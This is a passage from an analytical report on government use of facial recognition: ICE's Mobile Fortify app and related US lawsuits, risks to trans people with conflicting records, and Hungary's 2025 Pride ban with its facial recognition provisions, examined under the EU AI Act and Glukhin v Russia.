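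ICE plans to extend these searches to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, describes a second app that would let local officers check a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 departments in 32 states are eligible. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objects that these local officers have no training in immigration decisions.

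### What the law requires when an officer asks

DHS maintains that the app is a lawful law enforcement tool. Immigration officers don't need a warrant to question someone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the country. To detain someone briefly, they need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is there unlawfully. The rules for questioning and detention don't mention face searches. Congress authorised a biometric system to track foreigners entering and leaving the country, but Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* notes that the system was for ports of entry.

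The department's privacy analysis states that "ICE does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent". Even if an officer asked before taking a photograph, most people could not freely agree, as informed consent requires, because the officer is armed, may be masked, and can decide whether they go home. They may also fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

American courts use a weaker idea of choice, under which people can be legally free to refuse even if they don't know it or are afraid to. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on immigration raids where some armed officers stood near factory exits while others questioned the workers. It held that the officers had not detained the workforce, because a reasonable person would have believed they could keep working and moving about. The court had ruled in 1973, in a case about a car search, that consent can be valid even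 if police never mention the right to refuse.

Officers may not need consent for the photograph. In another 1973 case, the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can expect "his face will be a mystery to the world". On that view, photographing a face in the street captures nothing private. The best reply is that a glance at a stranger does not reveal their name, nationality and immigration history. In 2018 the court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements, even though other people could have seen its owner at each place. A face search reveals less about a person's movements than such a record, and the court has not decided whether the same reasoning applies to face searches.

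ICE's refusal to let people opt out does not by itself legally require them to look at the camera. Holding a person's head or moving their body for a picture, as the officer did in Oregon, goes beyond pointing a phone at them. It is a use of force and needs its own justification. In practice, someone who pulls away risks being accused of resisting an officer.

The best argument for the app is that it can shorten a stop, because a citizen without identification might prefer a ten-second scan to hours in custody. This would justify scanning only people whom officers already have grounds to detain and who either have no documents or choose to be scanned, and it does not justify keeping a citizen's photograph for 15 years after officers have confirmed their citizenship.

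Future devices may let immigration officers scan faces without even appearing to ask. Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify*, a page that collects its coverage of the app, includes reports that DHS wants smart glasses with facial recognition for these officers. A person can see a raised phone and object, but may not notice a search by an officer who is looking at them through glasses.

### The lawsuits and the bills in Congress

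Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration campaign in the Chicago area that had led to more than 2,800 arrests. The practices they challenged included face scanning, roving patrols, arrests without warrants and tear gas. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the face scanning the "Biometric Scanning Policy". DHS called the suit "baseless", according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics*.

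On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding whether the scans were legal. A plaintiff seeking an order against future conduct must face a real and immediate threat on the day they sue. But by January the campaign "had largely died down", according to Ellis, quoted in Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026), and the government had moved its attention to Minnesota. Ellis added that she did not condone the government's actions.

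The state and city may file a new complaint by 1 February 2027. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that the judge advised them to limit it to policies that directly affect them and that officers are actively enforcing when they file. A narrower case about face scans might meet that test if officers are still scanning people in Illinois.

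Other suits concern people who watch or protest against immigration raids. A class action in Maine accuses DHS of using facial recognition against protesters. In July 2026 three observers sued separately, claiming that DHS had illegally recorded them and then cancelled their membership of programmes that speed trusted travellers through border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data about a person can feed into CBP's screening, which makes a link between the recordings and the cancellations more plausible. None of these suits is known to have led to a final ruling on whether officers may scan faces in the street.

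Democrats in Congress have proposed two main restrictions. A Senate bill from February 2026 would bar ICE and CBP from using facial recognition. Thompson's House bill would confine the phone apps to ports of entry and require DHS to delete citizens' photographs within 12 hours, as it already does at airports. Neither is known to have passed either chamber. If they are not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

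### Trans migrants and records that disagree

The lawsuits and testimony about Mobile Fortify mainly concern race, migration and protest, so they do not show how often the app causes problems for trans people. DHS's inventory entry gives no error rates for any group. In 2025, ICE also stopped publishing the number of trans people in its detention centres, which makes it harder for outsiders to study what happens to them.

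The app could expose a trans person even when it works correctly. Suppose a trans woman entered the country on a visa with her former name and an M, then changed her name and got a state driving licence with an F. A correct match would show the officer her old name and sex marker. The officer might think the licence is fake, and if ICE treats the app's result as definitive, showing more of her current papers might not help. The officer might also read her old name aloud, which is a risk with British police alerts too. This is especially dangerous for someone who fled persecution for being trans, because people from her home country may overhear.

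If sex markers conflicted as often among the people ICE scanned as in NIST's border photographs, 100,000 scans would include about 200 people with conflicting records, though typing errors could explain some of these. Government policy is likely to create more conflicts. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to issue passports showing only a person's sex at birth while a lawsuit over the policy continued. A trans citizen who renews a passport can therefore end up with different sex markers on the old and new passports.

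Officers could at least ask privately about former names before they treat a mismatch as fraud. A trans person whose face has changed too much for the software to recognise can still be exposed. The officer can take fingerprints instead, which hormones do not change, and these can lead to the same earlier record.

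## Hungary's use of facial recognition against Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary became the first country in the European Union to outlaw LGBT-themed assemblies, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). The same law let police use facial recognition to find out who attended. Unlike American immigration officers, who scan faces to check whether people may be in the country, Hungarian police could now identify citizens who had only joined a march.

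Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, had warned Pride organisers that February "not to bother preparing for this year's parade". Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) says members of parliament introduced the bill on 17 March, avoiding the public consultation required for government bills. Parliament passed it the next day.

### Three changes in one law

*Act III of 2025*, passed by Hungary's National Assembly, made three changes that took effect on 15 April 2025. The first banned Pride marches. Since 2021, section 6/A of Hungary's Child Protection Act had prohibited showing under-18s any content that promotes or portrays homosexuality, gender reassignment or "deviation from the self-identity corresponding to the sex at birth". The new law forbade any assembly that breaks this rule or presents the "core element" of the prohibited content. Broadcasters can show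 such content late at night, but marches take place in the street, where any child might see them.

The second change added a specific infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, for taking part in an assembly that breaks the child protection rule. Going to an assembly that police had banned was already an infraction. People commit the new one if they respond to a public announcement and keep taking part after police at the scene have told them the assembly is forbidden. The fine can reach €500.

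The third change opened facial recognition to every infraction. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* gives jaywalking as an example.

| | Before | From 15 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pride marches | Lawful if organisers notified the police | Forbidden if they show content banned for minors |
| Attending | An infraction if police had banned the march | A specific infraction for these marches, after a warning at the scene |
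| Facial recognition | Crimes, and infractions punishable by confinement | Crimes and all infractions |

The ban created an offence, which gave police a legal reason to run a facial recognition search. Enforcing the ban without facial recognition would have meant stopping marchers one by one to ask their names, which is hardly possible in a large crowd.

Hungary's presidential office, the Sándor Palace, defended the law as protecting children from unsolicited influences on their upbringing. Parents can switch off a television more easily than they can avoid a parade. However, the ban did not depend on what marchers wore or did. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a proposal to repeal the rules, reports that under rulings of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, any appearance of homosexuality or trans identity makes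 an assembly unlawful. Identifying adults after a march also does not protect children who have already seen it.

Parliament strengthened the ban in April 2025 by amending the constitution. The amendment puts children's rights above every other fundamental right except the right to life (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). A companion bill removed gender identity from the law against discrimination.

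### From a picture of the crowd to a fine

The Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee give the most detailed account of the procedure in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for a UN expert on freedom of assembly. Police film almost every assembly with handheld cameras, drones, camera vans and cameras they install along the route. They can also obtain footage from security cameras.

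To search for a face, officers must first open formal proceedings over an infraction. They then send a still to the facial recognition system, which the Ministry of Energy operates. The software makes a template of the face and compares it with templates in a national register, which draws on official photographs such as those for identity cards and passports. It returns the five closest matches, each with a technical code that links it to a person's records. Police may choose a suspect from them.

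Most of the five faces returned will usually belong to someone other than the marcher, as in other searches that return a fixed number of faces. If the marcher is a visitor from abroad who is not in the register, all five will be wrong. In some other Hungarian searches, a trained analyst compares the faces, but the automatic procedure for infractions does not require this.

Even a correct match proves only that someone was there. To establish the new infraction, police would also have to show that the person had received the warning and stayed. That would be difficult in a crowd of hundreds of thousands, many of whom could not have heard an officer.

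A person who is fined cannot choose community service or confinement instead of paying. The tax authority collects unpaid fines, and according to the three groups, an appeal does not stop collection. The state must spend the money from fines on child protection.

Covering one's face at any assembly in Hungary, banned or not, is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Someone who wore a mask to a banned Pride march to hide from the cameras and avoid a €500 fine would therefore risk a much heavier penalty.

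The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities how accurate and how fast the software was, but they refused to answer. Police bodies said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications. When the group asked how police would handle thousands of simultaneous identifications, officials said only that they could merge related cases.

### Why a correct match can do more harm

A more accurate search could have protected the people in the United States who were wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them, but it would not protect a Pride marcher in Hungary.

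Suppose police submit 1,000 faces from a march, all belonging to people in the register. Software that ranks the right person first for 500 of them exposes 500 marchers and puts up to 500 strangers at risk of a fine. Software that gets 990 right exposes 990 marchers and puts at most ten strangers at risk. Greater accuracy protects people who stayed at home, who would otherwise have to prove that they had not been at Pride, but it leaves marchers almost no chance of going unrecognised.

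A police record that someone attended Pride is also sensitive, because people who read it may guess that the person is gay or trans. That guess may be wrong, since many people go to support friends or to protest against the government. A fine sent to a family home could also out someone to relatives. The AI Act's ban on software that infers sexual orientation would not help, because this software only identifies the person, and any guess about their orientation is made by whoever reads the file.

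Hungary abolished legal gender recognition in 2020, so official records usually show trans marchers' sex at birth and often a name they no longer use. As with British police alerts, a correct match could reveal this to an officer, and in Hungary the fine could also arrive in the old name.

### The marches in Budapest and Pécs

Police allowed some LGBT events after April 2025 and banned others. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that they accepted four demonstrations on 17 May, the International Day Against Homophobia, and protected a small rainbow march. On 26 May they banned another march, partly because it resembled earlier Pride events. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned that decision on 31 May.

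The court's later rulings favoured the police. Amnesty International's annual report, *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*, says that the court upheld every ban that organisers challenged. This is hard to reconcile with the ruling of 31 May unless the report counts only final outcomes. The banned events included a demonstration for trans people's rights and a protest against the ban on that demonstration.

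Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 as a cultural event of the city government. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, argued that it did not need police permission. Attendance estimates range from about 200,000 to the organisers' figure of 400,000, and even the lowest makes it the largest Pride march in the city's history. Police did not break up the march, and the authorities later announced that they would not open infraction proceedings against participants.

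Pécs, in southern Hungary, held its own march on 4 October despite a ban that the Kúria had upheld. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that the government had threatened participants with fines. Record numbers attended, and police did not interfere with this march either.

*Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European organisation that works on the law of protest and civil society, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both marches. The sightings show that police may have been able to run searches, but not that they did. Such a van can also be used for ordinary recording, and people in the street cannot see whether an officer sends a still image to the register.

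Nobody is publicly known to have been fined after facial recognition identified them at either march. The evidence that nobody was fined this way is fairly strong for Budapest, where the authorities announced that they would not fine participants, and weaker for Pécs, where no similar promise is known. Police could still have identified people without fining them.

The organisers faced criminal proceedings instead. Police did not need facial recognition to identify them because they had acted openly. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the Pécs march, in February. Organising a banned assembly carries up to a year in prison.

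### Who stays away

The three groups argue that such a law deters people even if police never use it. Someone deciding whether to march cannot know if a camera will record them, if police will run a search or if they will be fined. A teacher who has not told her school that she is a lesbian may decide not to take the risk.

The record turnout in Budapest counts against the claim that facial recognition keeps people away from Pride marches. The ban may have increased attendance, because the march became a protest against Orbán's government and attracted people who had never been to Pride.

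But turnout does not show who stayed at home. The new marchers may have had less to lose from a police record than some of the gay and trans people they came to support. A survey of participants in 2024 and 2025 could have tested this by asking whether their families and employers knew about their sexuality or gender. No such survey appears to exist.

Facial recognition may keep some people away from marches. In 2019 research for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events where police used live facial recognition. People do not always do what they tell a survey, and those respondents were not considering a march that the state had banned. London's police used the cameras in a protest operation in May 2026 to look for people on a watchlist, whereas Hungary's law made the marchers themselves possible suspects.

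### Real-time identification or a later search

The EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places since February 2025, with narrow exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. Attending a Pride march is punishable only by a fine, so it could not qualify as one of these serious crimes.

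The Act treats later searches more leniently. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether Hungary's procedure counts as real-time identification.

Act III of 2025 seems to describe a facial recognition search made after police have recorded a crowd. Police open proceedings, choose a still from the recording and send it to another body. The Act does not mention scanning a crowd live, although news reports often described the searches as live.

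The three groups reply that these steps could take very little time. The law does not say how police should open infraction proceedings or how many people one case can cover. During the march, officers could open a case without a judge's approval and send stills. The groups call this "near-real-time" identification.

The AI Act addresses this argument by including short delays in its definition of real-time identification, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Under that test, a search during an hours-long march could be illegal, while the same search a week later would fall outside the ban.

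The answer therefore depends on what police did and how fast the system works, and the authorities refused to disclose either. ECNL concludes that the law likely violates the Act, which is a reasonable reading of the powers the law gives police. But the ban covers the use of a system, and no real-time search at a Hungarian Pride march is publicly documented.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems forbid police from using later identification in an untargeted way without a link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. Searching a whole crowd over an infraction would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. But the rules did not yet apply in 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing them.

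More than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. Ursula von der Leyen, its president, had publicly urged Hungary to let the Budapest march go ahead, but her appeal was about the ban, not facial recognition. The Commission is not known to have decided whether the facial recognition rules broke the AI Act, or to have taken Hungary to court over them. A year after the law passed, ECNL wrote that Hungary's use of the technology "remains unchallenged".

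The Commission had some reason for caution. It would have needed evidence of how the searches worked, and the Act's rules on penalties took effect only in August 2025, after the Budapest march. It also already had a case before the EU's Court of Justice against the 2021 child protection law, on which the ban depended, although that case could not settle whether police may use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd.

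### Glukhin v Russia

The European Court of Human Rights had considered a similar use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia*, decided in July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who faced prison. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a demonstration using a "quickly assembled" object.

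Glukhin argued that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's live cameras. Russian law did not require police to record such searches, so he could not prove they had happened. The court accepted his account because the government had not clearly denied it or explained how else officers had found him so quickly.

The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. He had protested peacefully, endangered nobody and committed only a minor offence. They held that using facial recognition in those circumstances was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". They did not rule out the technology for serious crimes.

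The ruling matters for Hungary because the court condemned both kinds of search. A government that showed its searches were not "real-time" might escape the AI Act's ban, but it would still have to justify identifying a peaceful protester over a minor offence. The ruling also helps with the problem of secrecy, because the court was willing to draw conclusions from a government's silence. A Hungarian marcher would still need some sign that police had searched for them, such as a fine they could not otherwise explain.

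In *Bayev v Russia* in 2017, the same court had already ruled against Russia's ban on "gay propaganda" aimed at minors and rejected the argument that it protected children. Hungary could have made that argument about its own law to distinguish it from Glukhin's case, saying that his cardboard figure threatened no one. The court had also ruled in 2010 that Moscow's repeated bans on Pride marches violated the right to assembly.

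Glukhin's protest had nothing to do with LGBT rights. Russian police have used facial recognition widely against political protesters, and Reuters found in 2023 that it had played a part in hundreds of arrests. The danger to LGBT people increased that November, when Russia's Supreme Court declared an undefined "international LGBT movement" extremist. Within days, police raided Moscow venues and photographed visitors' documents, which let them identify people without facial recognition. There is no well-documented case of Russian police using facial recognition to identify someone because they were gay or trans.

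### The ruling, the new government and the 2026 march

On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions on LGBT content violated EU law, including the EU treaty article that sets out the union's basic values. The judgment did not concern facial recognition, but the assembly ban was based on those restrictions and could hardly remain lawful without them.

Orbán had lost the parliamentary election that month. Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won a two-thirds majority, took office in May. Police accepted that year's Budapest Pride, which took place on 27 June without restrictions. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel, citing the EU ruling.

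The police gave no such explanation. In Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026), Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union points out that the ban was still law on the day of the march. He asks why police used it in 2025 if they found no reason to use it in 2026. He suspects they followed the government's wishes both times. If he is right, another government could have the marches banned again while the law remains.

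Magyar told RTL, in *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), that police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules. The official English translation of the law supports him, since it uses the words "may prohibit" for such an assembly. But in the Hungarian text, which has no "may", police prohibit the assembly if they have good grounds to think it breaks the rule. Magyar also said his government would change the law if civil society groups thought this necessary.

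On 18 June, six groups asked Parliament to repeal the assembly ban and the new infraction, and to restore the pre-March 2025 limits on facial recognition. The previous parliament had refused to debate repeal when its Justice Committee rejected an opposition bill in November 2025.

On 13 October 2026 Parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban on "promoting" or portraying homosexuality and trans identity from the Child Protection Act. The new rule covers content that could "seriously impair" a child's development, whatever its subject (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). Tamás Dombos of Háttér Society, one of the groups that had asked for repeal, told the BBC he was "very happy" with the vote (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*). He also called for legal recognition of trans people, which Hungary still refuses.

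It is unclear whether the October vote repealed the assembly ban or the facial recognition rule. Both were in force in June, and press reports of the vote mention neither. *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (Benics, 2026) summarises the bill's stated aims, which concern dangers to children such as pornography, sexual exploitation and abuse, not assemblies or police searches.

The vote should still have removed most of the ban's effect. The assembly law has no list of forbidden subjects of its own and instead refers to section 6/A, so deleting homosexuality and trans identity from that section leaves police with little basis for stopping a Pride march. A hostile government could argue that a march "seriously impairs" children, but it would have to overcome the EU court's ruling.

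The facial recognition rule does not depend on section 6/A. Unless Parliament has changed it separately, police can still use facial recognition on anyone they suspect of an infraction. That could include people who organise a protest at a different time or place from the one they gave police, or who walk in the road after a march has officially ended.
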